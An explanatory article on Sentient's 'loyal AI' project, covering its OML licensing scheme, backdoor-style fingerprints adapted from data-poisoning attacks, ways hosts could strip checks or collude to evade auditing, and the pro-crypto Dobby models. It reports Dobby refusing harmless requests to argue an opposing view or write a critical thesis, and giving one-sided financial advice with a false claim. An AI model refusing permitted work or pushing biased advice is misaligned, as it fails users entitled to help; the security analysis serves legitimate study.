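# Sentient's "loyal AI" and its open AGI programme

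## Sentient and what it means by loyal AI

Sentient is a project, begun in 2024, to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, software able to do any intellectual task a person can) open and owned by communities instead of companies. It calls this "loyal AI", meaning AI that a community owns, controls and aligns with its values. The project combines machine learning with the technology behind cryptocurrencies. It has produced a scheme for distributing AI models, a family of chatbot models named Dobby, and software for AI agents, and it has offered grants to outside developers. Whether this is an alternative to OpenAI or Google depends a good deal on what "loyal" means, and Sentient's documents use the word in more than one way.

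### Founders, money and legal entities

Two of the three founders are academics. Pramod Viswanath is an engineering professor at Princeton whose research interests, according to CoinDesk, include blockchains and communication algorithms. SiliconANGLE, in *Open-source AI platform Sentient raises $85M co-led by Peter Thiel’s Founder’s Fund* (2024), credits him with co-inventing Flash-OFDM, a technique behind 4G mobile networks. Himanshu Tyagi is an associate professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The third founder, Sandeep Nailwal, co-founded Polygon, a blockchain business.

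A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which add to it only by agreement, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. If Ana pays Ben one coin, every computer records the payment, and Ana cannot spend that coin again. Sentient plans to keep this kind of record for AI models, showing who owns what share of a model and who has paid to use it.

According to Bloomberg News in *AI-Crypto Startup Raises $85 Million in Deal Led by Thiel’s Fund* (2024), the idea came out of a conversation in January 2024 between Nailwal and Sreeram Kannan, founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, who then brought in the two academics. Some lists also name Sensys, a venture studio led by the crypto investor Kenzi Wang, as a fourth co-founder.

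Sewoong Oh of the University of Washington appears on none of these lists but contributed much to the central technical idea. *OML and the Sentient Protocol* (Finch and the Sentient team, 2024) describes a symposium at which Viswanath argued for a new way of distributing models, Oh explained how to recognise a model after its release, and Tyagi laid out the protocol around it. Oh adapted a known attack. An attacker who slips doctored examples into training data can make an image classifier label an image "deer" whenever a particular pixel is black. A model's owner can plant a secret trigger in the same way and later use it to identify a copy.

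Sentient Labs announced an $85 million seed round on 2 July 2024, led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and two crypto investors, Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures. The company did not disclose a valuation. Khatri (2024) interviewed six of the backers for *Top VCs reveal why they invested $85 million in AI-crypto startup Sentient* and found that the founders impressed them most. Joey Krug of Founders Fund told Khatri that at the time of the first cheque it was "sort of unclear whether it was even possible", though by July Krug thought it very likely that Sentient would solve the problem to some degree. Nailwal conceded to Bloomberg News that the team had "not completely formalized" how the system would run. The funding is therefore good evidence that investors had confidence in the founders, but it tells us very little about the mechanism. The white paper describing the mechanism appeared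 only in September 2024, according to the timeline in Cheng's (2025) lecture slides, *OML*.

Coinone's *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a disclosure sheet from a South Korean crypto exchange, lists three legal entities under the name "Sentient": Sentient Labs in the United States, and Sentient Labs Pte. Ltd. and the Sentient Foundation in Singapore. That probably explains why, on the day of the funding news, one outlet placed the startup in Singapore and another in San Francisco. Labs raised the venture money and does the research and product work. The Foundation describes itself as a nonprofit that awards grants, sets standards and campaigns for open AGI.

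The Sentient Foundation (2026) announced its "launch" on 19 February 2026, but it was founded earlier, and its name had been in use for well over a year. *OML*, the 2024 white paper by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, gives "Sentient Foundation" as the affiliation of Viswanath, Tyagi and Nailwal. A press release from Sentient (2025) cited the $85 million seed round and, a few paragraphs later, called the organisation "a non-profit" and linked to the Foundation's website. Coinone's sheet, dated 20 January 2026, already listed the Foundation as a legal entity.

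The announcement gives no reason for its timing. The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that the project wanted to publicly distinguish two bodies that had shared one identity, a company that builds things and a nonprofit that promotes its cause. The timing is consistent with this, since Coinone was preparing to list the project's token in January, and ChainCatcher's copy of the token plan reserved 19.55% of the supply for research, the wider ecosystem and the running of the Foundation. The distinction is still unclear in places. The February announcement credits Labs with the Dobby models, but they are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under an account named Sentient Foundation, which the site labels a "company".

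### The argument against closed labs

Sentient's case for loyal AI starts with the question of who decides what a model learns. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes training as a form of consensus, because a language model that learns to predict the next word from an enormous pool of human writing also absorbs the opinions in it. The paper objects that nobody deliberately sought humanity's opinion. A few companies picked the data, and teams inside them then picked which parts would shape the model's values. Viswanath also objects that tens of millions of people can now build AI, but have to seek their reward through citations, GitHub stars and leaderboard places, hoping that one of a few dominant firms will hire them.

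A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A closed lab keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. Customers send questions to the lab's computers and get answers back. Cheng and colleagues accept that this lets the lab moderate content and block misuse. But the lab can also filter the question, alter the answer or swap the model for another, and the customer has to trust the lab with whatever the question contains.

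Open weights remove that dependence. Anyone can download them, so a hospital could run Meta's Llama model on its own machines and never send a patient's record outside the building. It could also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. A few thousand of the hospital's own discharge letters might teach it the house style. However, the model's maker earns nothing from each use and has little say over it. Meta's licence requires firms with more than 700 million monthly users to get its express permission before using Llama, but as the white paper points out, Meta can enforce that term only if it can recognise a model derived from Llama.

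Sentient therefore proposes a third format, OML ("Open, Monetizable, Loyal"), in which people run the model on their own machines but the owner still authorises each use and can charge for it. The first working version, OML 1.0, does not physically stop hosts from cheating, but it penalises those who are caught, using a method from blockchains. Anyone who wants to host the model puts up a deposit, called a stake, and loses some or all of it if they are proven to have broken the rules, which is called slashing. Suppose a host stakes $10,000 to run a chatbot and promises to register every question with Sentient. A checker posing as an ordinary customer then asks a secret test question. If the reply shows that the host is running the model, and the host never registered the question, the host can lose some or all of the $10,000.

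The economic step is the weakest part of this argument. In an explainer for Decentralised.co, Shlok Khemani attributes what was then a clear quality gap between open and closed models to open models' lack of income. Closed labs can spend billions on training because every use of their models brings in revenue. But the Foundation's 2026 announcement cites the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as proof that open models can match or beat closed ones. If so, the lack of direct income has not stopped people from building them. In *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, a revised version of the white paper, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) respond that DeepSeek depends on money from its parent's hedge fund, a fragile arrangement that few others could copy. Khemani similarly argues that Meta can afford to give Llama away because it does not depend on selling access to models, and that it could stop at any time.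 It is reasonable to worry about how long the supply of open models will last, but that is a weaker claim than saying that open weights cannot make money.

OML also does not fully resolve the complaint that one party decides what everyone's AI may do. It gives an owner authority over every use of a model, and its definition does not require that owner to be a community, so a closed lab could adopt the format. Users would still benefit, since they could keep their data on their own machines and the owner could not alter a copy after publishing it. But in the revised paper, they need the owner's approval even to fine-tune their own copy. Sentient's promise that communities will be in charge comes from its use of the word "loyal", not from OML.

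### Three meanings of "loyal"

In the OML papers, loyalty means that a model needs its owner's permission to answer. An ideal OML model gives a useful answer only when the request carries an authorisation that the owner issued for that particular input, and the check happens before the answer is released. Cheng and colleagues distinguish loyalty from monetisation. A host who fails to pay can lose a deposit afterwards, but loyalty "may not have an economic foundation" and so needs enforcement upfront, since confiscating a deposit does not take back instructions for making a poison. OML 1.0 falls short of that standard because it detects and punishes violations after they happen. The white paper's introduction describes it as making models "both open and monetizable" and omits "loyal", although a later section discusses how to achieve loyalty with the same tools.

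The symposium write-up defines loyalty more loosely, saying that loyal models behave as their creators intended and block uses that conflict with the "safe, ethical, values espoused by the model owner". A commenter asked whether this was entirely within the owner's control, and it is under the papers' definition.

In *Training AI to be Loyal*, Oh and colleagues define loyalty as community ownership plus alignment plus control. Ownership means that nobody uses the model without the community's approval and that the community shares the earnings. Alignment means that the model's values match the community's consensus. Control refers only to specific, predictable functions that the community builds into the model. Their best illustration of alignment and control working together is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. One part of it, trained on mathematicians' ordinary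 writing, suggests ideas, and another checks each step in the formal language Lean. Oh and colleagues call AlphaProof "loyal to mathematics" but concede that a company owns it, so it lacks the community ownership that their own definition requires.

Oh and colleagues want to collect the values of the "community" automatically and weight each member's by stake, partly to stop anyone from swinging the result with thousands of fake members. This is a sensible defence against fraud, but it gives a member with a hundred times the stake far more say over the model's values. The Foundation's Hugging Face page promises AGI loyal "not to corporations, but to humanity", whereas a stake-weighted vote would represent only token holders, and the largest holders most.

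For Dobby, loyalty has a narrower meaning, close to stubbornness. *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, the description Sentient published alongside one of the models, defines loyalty as "not changing its allegiance to freedom and crypto even under immense duress". Duress here means prompting. When asked to play an economics professor and write an opening statement on why crypto is worthless, Dobby defended crypto. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same request, wrote the attack.

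Dobby is not loyal in the OML sense. Anyone can download it under Meta's Llama licence, run it without authorisation from Sentient or any community, and fine-tune the pro-crypto views out of it. Oh and colleagues admit that technical defences against such retraining have had little success, and they rely on the threat of slashing instead. In their example, a rogue host takes a model built around free speech, retrains it to refuse political questions, and loses the deposit when checkers find out. But slashing can only penalise a host who has signed an agreement and put up a stake, and a person who downloads Dobby from Hugging Face has done neither.

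A model can also meet the OML definition of loyalty and fail the Dobby test. An example would be a model that answers only requests its owner has signed, but then argues for or against Bitcoin as the user prefers.

None of these properties makes a model safe for people other than its owner and community. An owner who can authorise every use can authorise harmful ones, and a community can agree on values that are bad for outsiders, who have no stake or vote. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on Khemani's explainer, saying that the protocol penalises unauthorised use but has no safety test for a model before it enters the system.

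When a user asked Dobby for the best way to "yolo" their money, slang for betting it all, it replied: "Put it in Bitcoin. That's the play." It said that Bitcoin was volatile and told the user to do some research, but still recommended buying. The Llama model that Sentient built Dobby from declined the same request and offered general guidance on financial planning. Sentient reports that Dobby still resists dangerous and criminal questions, but lists financial advice among the guardrails that broke. In recommending Bitcoin to someone about to bet their savings, Dobby showed its loyalty by breaking that guardrail.

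## The OML proposal: open weights under an owner's control, 2024 to 2025

An OML model takes two inputs, the user's question and a permission that the owner issued for that exact question. It answers as well as the original model if the permission is valid, and badly if the permission is missing or was issued for a different question.

Suppose a law firm wants to use an OML model on its own computer to translate a contract. The computer sends a scrambled version of the contract to the model's owner, along with a fee. The owner signs the scrambled text with a secret key and returns the signature, which serves as permission. The firm then feeds the contract and the signature into the model. The signature works only for that contract, so the firm has to ask again for the next one.

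Cheng and colleagues promise four properties for the format. Authorisation means that the model answers an input well only with the owner's permission for that input. Fidelity means that permitted users get the same quality as from the original model. Protection means that nobody can easily forge a permission or recover an unprotected copy. Low overhead means that these controls add little computing time.

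Protection is the hard part because the user has the whole file. In the most obvious design, a few lines of code in front of the model check the signature and stop if it is wrong. A user who can't forge the signature can still delete those lines and run what is left as an ordinary model, for free. A closed lab doesn't have this problem because its checks run on its own computers. An OML owner has to hide the check inside something that an attacker can take apart and study for as long as they like.

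### What the theorems establish

By October 2025 Cheng and colleagues had added three theorems on how far protection can go. One shows that no protection can stop an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries from copying the model. If a model grades chess openings and only 500 openings exist, the attacker can pay for all 500 answers, store them in a table and stop using the model. A language model has far too many possible questions for a table, but the attacker can train a new model on its answers and, with enough of them, make the copy as close to the original as they like.

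The paper's second theorem is that an OML model can resist attackers with realistic limits if a strong form of program obfuscation exists. This form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. The owner would write a program that runs the model if the signature is valid and returns noise otherwise, then scramble the program and publish it. To get good answers without permission, an attacker would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible.

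The argument that an attacker can't remove the check is less rigorous. Cheng and colleagues reason that a tool for removing it from one obfuscated program would also work on every equivalent program, including those that build the check into the model's own arithmetic. That is a contradiction only if at least one program with the check built in this way resists the tool, which they assume without proving. They don't propose building such a system, because this kind of obfuscation scales very badly.

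The remaining theorem concerns how many authorised answers a copier needs. In simplified form, the number is enough once it reaches

C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the average error the copier will tolerate, δ is the chance of ending up with a worse copy than that, d measures the complexity of the family of models the copier searches, and C is a constant. A copier who wants half the error therefore needs about four times as many answers. An owner who wants to stop such a copier must keep the number of authorised answers below roughly this level.

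That is of limited use to an owner. The proof leaves C unspecified, so nobody can calculate a limit from it. It also doesn't show that staying under the limit is safe, because a cleverer copier, perhaps one who starts from an existing open model, might need far fewer answers. A limit is also hard to reconcile with the business plan, because a popular host collects authorised answers all day and its customers pay for them.

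### Ways of building one

No practical design delivers all four promises. Cheng and colleagues compare several approximations, which differ enormously in overhead.

| Construction | What protects the model | Main weakness | Extra computing cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Scrambled code that hides the permission check | Skilled engineers can eventually undo it | Small | Usable now |
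| Secure hardware | A sealed part of the chip where the model runs | Chip flaws, and trust in the chip's maker | Modest | Available on ordinary processors, arriving on AI chips |
| Homomorphic encryption | Weights that stay encrypted while in use | Speed | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times | Impractical for large models |
| Hybrid ("melange") | Strong protection for some layers, obfuscation for the rest | Depends on the weakest part | Depends on the split | A proposed design |
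| Fingerprinting (OML 1.0) | A fine after detection | Doesn't stop the model answering | Small | Implemented |

Software obfuscation can be added to any model with little effort. Many neural networks replace negative numbers with zero, a step they repeat millions of times. One of the paper's examples changes this step to max(x, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. A valid signature leaves the result unchanged, but without one every number below 1 becomes 1, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. An attacker who works out what v does can set it to 1 everywhere. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to defeat the obfuscation eventually, however advanced it is.

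Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. The owner distributes an encrypted model. The chip proves that it is running the owner's unaltered program, receives the key and decrypts the model only inside the sealed area. Of the practical options, this comes closest to the original idea. But the user has to buy or rent a compatible machine, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer, whose products have had security flaws. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, this protection was on the market only for ordinary processors, and Nvidia was working with cloud companies to offer it on its H100 AI chips, so their assessment of this method's readiness is the one most likely to be out of date.

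Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is very secure, but in this design the law firm would have to send its contract to the owner in plain text. The owner would encrypt the contract, the firm would run the encrypted model at perhaps a thousandth of the normal speed or less, and the owner would decrypt the result. The firm might as well use a closed lab, which would also see the contract but would do the computing itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the owner could encrypt the contract inside secure hardware, which would keep it private but would again require trusting a chip maker.

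Their hybrid protects one part of the model with encryption or secure hardware and obfuscates the rest. An attacker who defeats the obfuscation still has to rebuild the protected part by paying for answers and training on them, so the attack costs the price of the queries plus the training. If rebuilding took ten million queries at one cent each, the queries alone would cost $100,000. Cheng and colleagues describe this cost as a guaranteed minimum, however clever the attacker, but I would be surprised if that held in practice.

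Learning theory gives minimums of this kind for the hardest model in a family, but the model being sold may be much easier to imitate.

### How OML 1.0 works

OML 1.0 drops the idea of a model that refuses and relies on catching hosts who don't report what they do.

A company that wants to run a chatbot on a Sentient model signs a licence, puts up a stake and receives its own copy, which contains fingerprints particular to that company. The company sends each customer's question to Sentient's platform with a fee and gets back a signed permission, which works as a receipt. It can send these requests in batches to avoid slowing the chatbot down.

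Meanwhile, provers pose as customers and ask the secret fingerprint questions. A prover sends the question and the chatbot's reply to a verifier, which in the basic version is Sentient's platform. The verifier looks for a matching permission in the log. If it finds one, the company reported the query and there is no penalty. Otherwise, the verifier compares the reply with the secret answer, and a match leads to slashing. The company also pays if it gave the copy to someone who then broke the rules.

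Provers might cheat too, by tipping off a host or inventing evidence against one. The design therefore gives each prover a different set of secret questions, without the answers. A single honest prover with enough questions can then catch a cheating host.

The chance that a cheating host escapes detection is (1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the share of queries it leaves unreported and n is the number of checks. A host that hides 1% of its queries has a 99% chance of passing any single check but only about a 0.7% chance of passing 500. A host that hides 0.1% would pass all 500 about 61% of the time, but on a million queries at one cent each, it would save only $10 while risking a stake of perhaps $10,000.

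The formula assumes that the host can't tell provers from customers. A host could report every question from new accounts and hide only those from long-standing customers, so few checks would be among the hidden questions. The formula also assumes that every fingerprint still works. If half had stopped working, the host hiding 1% would escape detection in 500 checks about 8% of the time instead of 0.7%. Asking a secret question may reveal it to the host, so the supply of fingerprints limits n, the number of checks Sentient can run.

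Two hosts with different copies can also collude by putting every question to both models and refusing to reply when the answers differ, which filters out any fingerprint that only one copy contains. Cheng and colleagues counter this by putting the same fingerprint in multiple copies. To catch a pair, the platform divides all hosts into three groups and makes three fingerprints, leaving each one out of a different group. Two colluders can belong to at most two groups, so their copies share at least one fingerprint, which gets through the filter. The platform can then rule out the group without that fingerprint and repeat the process on the remaining hosts.

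If the platform could add fingerprints as it went along, it could find two colluders among 1,000 hosts with about 60 questions. It has to add them before it distributes the copies, which means it needs more questions, but the number still grows slowly with the number of hosts. This scheme works against colluders who stay silent when their models disagree, and a similar one works against those who give the majority answer. Against colluders who choose their answers in cleverer ways, Cheng and colleagues have only a scheme that they say would need a prohibitive number of fingerprints.

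### Whether it prevents misuse

OML 1.0 punishes a host only after the model has answered, which is too late to prevent harm. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say that OML 1.0 addresses openness and monetisation "but not Loyalty".

Besides the timing problem, fingerprinting cannot detect private use. Someone could sign the licence, post the stake, download the model, disconnect the computer from the internet and spend a month writing phishing emails. Provers can question only a public service, so the stake would never be at risk. The 2024 white paper acknowledges this limit and recommends fingerprinting for builders who will tolerate some untracked local use but want a share of the money from public services. That is sensible for collecting royalties but unsuited to safety, since people planning harm have the most reason to keep their use private.

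Leaks create a similar gap, because someone who obtains a copy of the model from a careless host can use it privately without being detected. If they offer it to the public, the fingerprints lead back to the host, who is penalised.

Cheng and colleagues suggest an extension that would help with public hosts. The owner would train the model to give known safe replies to certain dangerous prompts, and provers would send those prompts along with the fingerprint questions. A host whose chatbot had stopped giving the safe replies could lose its stake for tampering with the safeguards. This would be an improvement on ordinary open weights, which have no such check, but it still wouldn't cover private use.

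Even a perfect OML model might not stop misuse. In the law firm example, the owner sees only a scrambled version of the contract. This protects the firm's privacy, but the owner can't tell a contract from a request for a poison recipe and would sign either one for the fee. To refuse dangerous questions, either the owner or something on the user's machine has to read them. Secure hardware is a possible solution, because the program in the sealed area could screen questions without showing them to anyone.

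Cheng and colleagues reply that OML 1.0 is a first step and that stronger versions will take years of research, which is a fair answer to the complaint that the system is incomplete. However, in the abstract listed for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they promise "cryptographically enforced usage authorization" and present OML 1.0 as a demonstration of practical feasibility. An OML 1.0 model works without authorisation. It may show that an owner can track and fine public hosts, but it does not prevent the misuse of open weights, and it is not evidence that anyone can build a model that gives no answers without authorisation.

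### Whether it is open

The claims about openness became more modest between 2024 and 2025. In *Whitepaper*, the announcement on Sentient's forum, Cheng, Contente and colleagues presented OML as a solution to the difficulty of making money from open-source software. The "O" stood for "Open", and the white paper itself required that people be able to run and improve a model on their own machines. In the later version, the "O" stands for "Open-access", and the title includes the phrase "Reconciling Open Access with Owner Control". Cheng and colleagues compare an open-access model to a compiled program, which people can download and run but can't easily read or change.

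In 2024 the researchers also announced a new scientific field, "AI-native cryptography", and named the system of stakes and checks the "Sentient protocol". In the later version the protocol became an "auditing protocol", and in the NeurIPS abstract the field became a new research direction. The new wording makes it easier to judge the proposal as research, separately from the company's product.

"Open-access" is the more accurate term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. An OML model is designed to require the owner's permission for use, so it fails the first requirement. Obfuscation or encryption would also prevent people from studying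 it, and the revised paper requires the owner's approval for fine-tuning.

OML 1.0 is more open than the ideal it is supposed to lead to. A host has the actual weights and can inspect, fine-tune and privately run them without reporting anything. OML 1.0 still isn't open source, because the host must sign a licence, put up a stake and pay for public use. The host's freedoms exist because enforcement is weak. Hiding the weights in secure hardware would strengthen enforcement and give the owner more control over misuse, but it would also take away most of what a host can now do with its copy.

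## Dobby: a model trained to hold a community's values, 2025

Dobby was Sentient's first attempt at a model whose values match a community's, the part of loyalty that OML doesn't cover. Sentient made every version by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. The first two, Leashed and Unhinged, were small models with 8 billion weights each ("8B"). Both are blunt and jokey, but Unhinged swears much more. The oldest files on the Sentient Foundation's Hugging Face page date from 24 January 2025. A 70-billion-weight version of Unhinged followed on 12 February, and an improved 8B version, Unhinged Plus, on 4 June. As of March 2026, the page listed no newer Dobby.

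### How Sentient trained it

Oh and colleagues describe five kinds of training data. Some of it favoured cryptocurrency, some argued for libertarian ideas, and some came from Sentient's own OML white paper, even though the dataset was meant to carry a community's values. General exercises in maths, coding and following instructions helped preserve Llama's abilities. The last kind dealt with harmful requests and was meant to keep Dobby's guardrails in place while making it reply as a person might instead of flatly refusing.

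Sentient generated synthetic examples and looked for a mixture that would give Dobby the intended opinions without making it less capable or less safe. Oh and colleagues left the details to a technical report that was still forthcoming in February 2025.

It is harder to make a model keep a view when a user pushes against it. For this, Oh and colleagues propose adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training so that it learns to resist. The community first writes down its values in terms that both people and a language model can understand, and a second model then acts as judge. Suppose the trainers tell Dobby to pretend that it lost its life savings to crypto and to explain why Bitcoin is a scam. If Dobby complies, the judge marks the answer as contrary to the community's values, and the trainers use that result to design further attacks. Oh and colleagues don't name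 the judge or report its scores, so it is hard to tell how much this step contributed to Dobby.

They also left out attacks that a computer optimises against a particular model, because each takes thousands of queries, which is costly. That reasoning makes sense for a model people can reach only through a company's paid service, but anyone can download Dobby and run thousands of queries on their own machine for little more than the price of the electricity.

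### What the tests found

Sentient says that each Dobby retains the performance of the Llama model it is based on. The scores below come from the descriptions, or model cards, that Sentient published with the models. The 70B scores are from *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* and the 8B scores are from *Dobby-Mini-Unhinged-Plus-Llama-3.1-8B*.

| Test | Llama 70B | Dobby 70B | Llama 8B | Unhinged 8B | Plus 8B |
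|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.789 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.547 | 0.550 | 0.380 | 0.367 | 0.377 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.320 | 0.310 | 0.321 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.488 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.418 | 0.421 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.515 |
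| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | – | – | 7.11 | 5.98 | 6.39 |
| Formatting | – | – | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The claim holds for knowledge and reasoning, where scores differ by a point or two in either direction, but not for following instructions. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as keeping an answer under a certain length, the 70B Llama missed about one instruction in fifteen and Dobby missed about one in seven. Dobby's stubbornness may be part of the reason, but its style probably matters too. Unhinged lost most of its ability to format an answer, and Plus regained it while keeping the pro-crypto stance.

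The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When Sentient launched the 8B models, it counted a prompt as passed only if the model followed every instruction in it, and Dobby beat Llama by 0.4455 to 0.4233. For the Plus release it scored each instruction separately, which put Unhinged behind. The launch card has a single column for both 8B models, and four of its scores exactly match Unhinged's later ones, so Leashed probably has no benchmark scores of its own there.

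MT-Bench comes closest to measuring what people would notice in a chat. GPT-4o marked the answers, under instructions not to fail them for profanity, and both Dobby models still scored below Llama, the small model Plus started from. Around the same time, Sentient claimed that Plus beat Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on personality, engagement and creativity, according to CryptoSlate's *Sentient’s AI chatbot Dobby Plus challenges OpenAI with open-source, user-governed AI model*. Those qualities differ from the general conversation that MT-Bench tests, so both results could be true.

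Only one of the tests, Freedom Bench, measures loyalty. Sentient built it in-house, generating candidates one at a time until one met a standard that the model card doesn't define. Sentient reports that Dobby "significantly outperforms" Llama at holding to freedom-based views under pressure. This suggests that the training worked, but Llama is a weak comparison because Meta never trained it to defend these views, and Sentient chose both the training data and the test. I would put more weight on a test written by outsiders who were trying to make Dobby abandon them.

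Sentient's claim that Dobby still resists dangerous and criminal questions rests on Sorry-Bench, an outside collection of potentially harmful requests. Dobby's guardrails on profanity and financial advice both broke. Sentient gives this summary in identical words for the 8B, 70B and Plus models, although they can behave quite differently. When asked for the best way to bet all of one's money, the 8B Unhinged model replied, "Buy Bitcoin, hold it, and stop asking dumb questions." The 70B model also insulted the user, but it recommended the stock market and told them to diversify. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the larger model gave safer financial advice.

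### Refusing to argue the other side

When asked to play an economics professor who thinks crypto is worthless, the 70B model kept to its pro-crypto position as firmly as Leashed did. It promised to "play along", but then called the professor's thesis lazy, claimed that Bitcoin had been beating government currencies for years, and told the class that crypto was the future of how people think about value.

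Dobby's answer is defensible. Sentient designed Dobby partly to run accounts on X, where strangers try to trick bots into embarrassing statements. An animal charity would want a bot that nobody could talk into praising dogfights. Dobby's bias is also declared, so users can allow for it. Ordinary models refuse harmless requests too. When a user asked for a one-sentence post backing Donald Trump's support for crypto, Llama declined and Dobby wrote it.

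Still, the professor's request was harmless. A lecturer might want the strongest attack on crypto so that students can practise answering it, and an investor might want to read it before buying. Dobby did not comply, and answered the professor as it would a troll. It also refused to help a student who needed a thesis criticising freedom of religion, and told the student to defend religious freedom instead. This is odd behaviour for a model loyal to personal freedom, because it disregards the student's choice of what to argue. Sentient lists "Rigid Viewpoints" among Dobby's limitations and warns that they "can reduce its flexibility on topics where neutrality is desired".

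The rigidity does more damage when the user sincerely wants information. The sample question in *How to use Sentient's Dobby-70B* (2025), a guide for developers, is whether Warren Buffett was right to call Bitcoin rat poison. Dobby called Buffett a dinosaur and Bitcoin an antidote to central banks, and mentioned no risks. In its answer to the user who wanted to bet everything, the 8B Leashed model said Bitcoin was "uncorrelated to stocks". But in 2022 Bitcoin lost more than half its value while American shares had their worst year since 2008. A judge that scores only loyalty to crypto is not set up to penalise false claims in crypto's favour.

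Alignment usually means that an AI system does what the relevant people intend. Dobby is aligned with Sentient, which intended it to have these opinions, but not with a user who wants the opposing view. Firm opinions also don't make a model safe. A model can defend Bitcoin against every adversarial prompt and still help someone make a weapon, so Sentient needed Sorry-Bench as well as Freedom Bench.

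They also don't ensure that people can fix a model's mistakes. Because Dobby was trained to resist persuasion, it may dismiss even good evidence from a user that a crypto scheme is a fraud. Fine-tuning can still correct Dobby, but it can just as easily make the model worse.

### Who chose the values

Sentient offered shares in Dobby through a "mint", in which each successful applicant got an NFT, a unique token on a blockchain. Applicants had to show that they were human and pass a randomised IQ test. On 6 February 2025 Sentient announced that it had completed the mint with more than 650,000 participants.

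It is unclear how many of them got a token. Seth's *Sentient Airdrop Attracts Over 661,000 Registrations* reports that 661,494 people registered beforehand, but that more than 27,000 transactions were stuck in a queue and some people spent hours on repeated failed attempts. Sentient's figure may therefore count sign-ups. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for developers, later gave a higher figure. Its page *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* (2025) describes the model as "owned and controlled by ~700,000 people".

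Whatever the number, Sentient had settled Dobby's values before most of these people could have had a say. The mint opened on 18 January, and within six days the 8B models were on Hugging Face with pro-crypto views trained in. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the data came from "a small-scale campaign and without smart contracts", the blockchain programs they hope will one day collect values automatically. They don't report who took part. Some future owners may have contributed, but a small campaign can't have established the consensus of 650,000 people.

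Sentient released the 8B models partly to gather feedback for the 70B model, and it credits users of Unhinged with the improvements to formatting, tone and longer conversations in Plus. This feedback did not change the pro-freedom and pro-crypto values that Sentient had given Dobby.

Oh and colleagues describe a process in which the community's consensus shapes the model. A defender could say that the owners instead consented by joining, much as people join a political party whose manifesto already exists. This fairly describes some communities, but it reverses the process and assumes that people joined because they agreed. Seth calls the campaign an "airdrop", the crypto term for a handout of tokens. Many people collect these tokens in the hope that they will be worth money.

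### What the owners received

Sentient promised that NFT holders could "later claim" ownership of the model and its fingerprints. On the 70B model's card, Sentient calls Dobby the first "community-owned" and "community-controlled" model, but further down it says that the community "will own Dobby" and will govern it through feedback, voting and data contributions. The evidence better fits the later wording, which puts community ownership and control in the future.

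Oh and colleagues say that a model can hold tens of thousands of fingerprints, far too few for each of 650,000 owners to have a different one. They also say that fingerprints must stay secret until used, because a host who knows one can easily remove it with further training. Sharing them among hundreds of thousands of strangers would seem to defeat their purpose, since any owner might be a host or sell a fingerprint to one.

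Owners do seem to have had a limited vote. The crypto exchange Bitget's *Sentient Airdrop Guide* describes a "Dobby Arena" where NFT holders could chat with the model up to ten times a day and vote on its responses. Regular use improved their chances of a reward. A developer can learn from such votes which answers people enjoy, but the voters don't get to decide what the model is for, and the reward gives them a reason to vote even if they don't care about the answer.

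Binding votes and payments were still plans in June 2025, when CryptoSlate reported that Sentient intended to develop a protocol with voting rights and profit-sharing. Sentient's model cards record no vote on Dobby's values and no payment to its owners. Payment would have been difficult, since anyone could download Dobby for free. Any charge would also depend on counting each use of the model, which Oh and colleagues described in February as the "next milestone".

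Meta's licence further limits what NFT holders can own. Dobby's weights are a modified copy of Llama's, and Sentient states that Meta's terms govern them. Those terms let a developer own its modifications, so Sentient could perhaps pass that right to NFT holders, but it can't give them Llama itself. The holders also can't make the weights exclusive again, because they have been released publicly.

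Sentient later launched a separate token, SENT. MEXC's *Sentient Crypto Airdrop Guide* (2026) lists community contributors, users of Sentient's chat service, social media influencers and open-source researchers among those eligible for free tokens. According to CoinDesk, holders who stake SENT can vote on the project's treasury, its software upgrades and the issue of new tokens, and can earn a share of revenue from the products they back. These rights are more substantial than those the Dobby NFT gave anyone in 2025, but they apply to the wider Sentient network, and voting on its treasury does not give holders a say in Dobby's opinions.

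### Weighting values by stake

Oh and colleagues also propose weighting votes by stake to choose a model's values. Suppose 999 members of a community stake 10 tokens each and one member stakes 10,000. If the 999 want a model that explains the risks of crypto and the other member doesn't, that member wins by 10,000 to 9,990. In organisations that vote by token, a few large holders often decide the result.

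Oh and colleagues reply that weighting by stake defeats fake members, since splitting 10,000 tokens among a thousand accounts gives their owner no extra weight. They add that the result should reflect what each owner has committed. One might also argue that people with more to lose will take more care.

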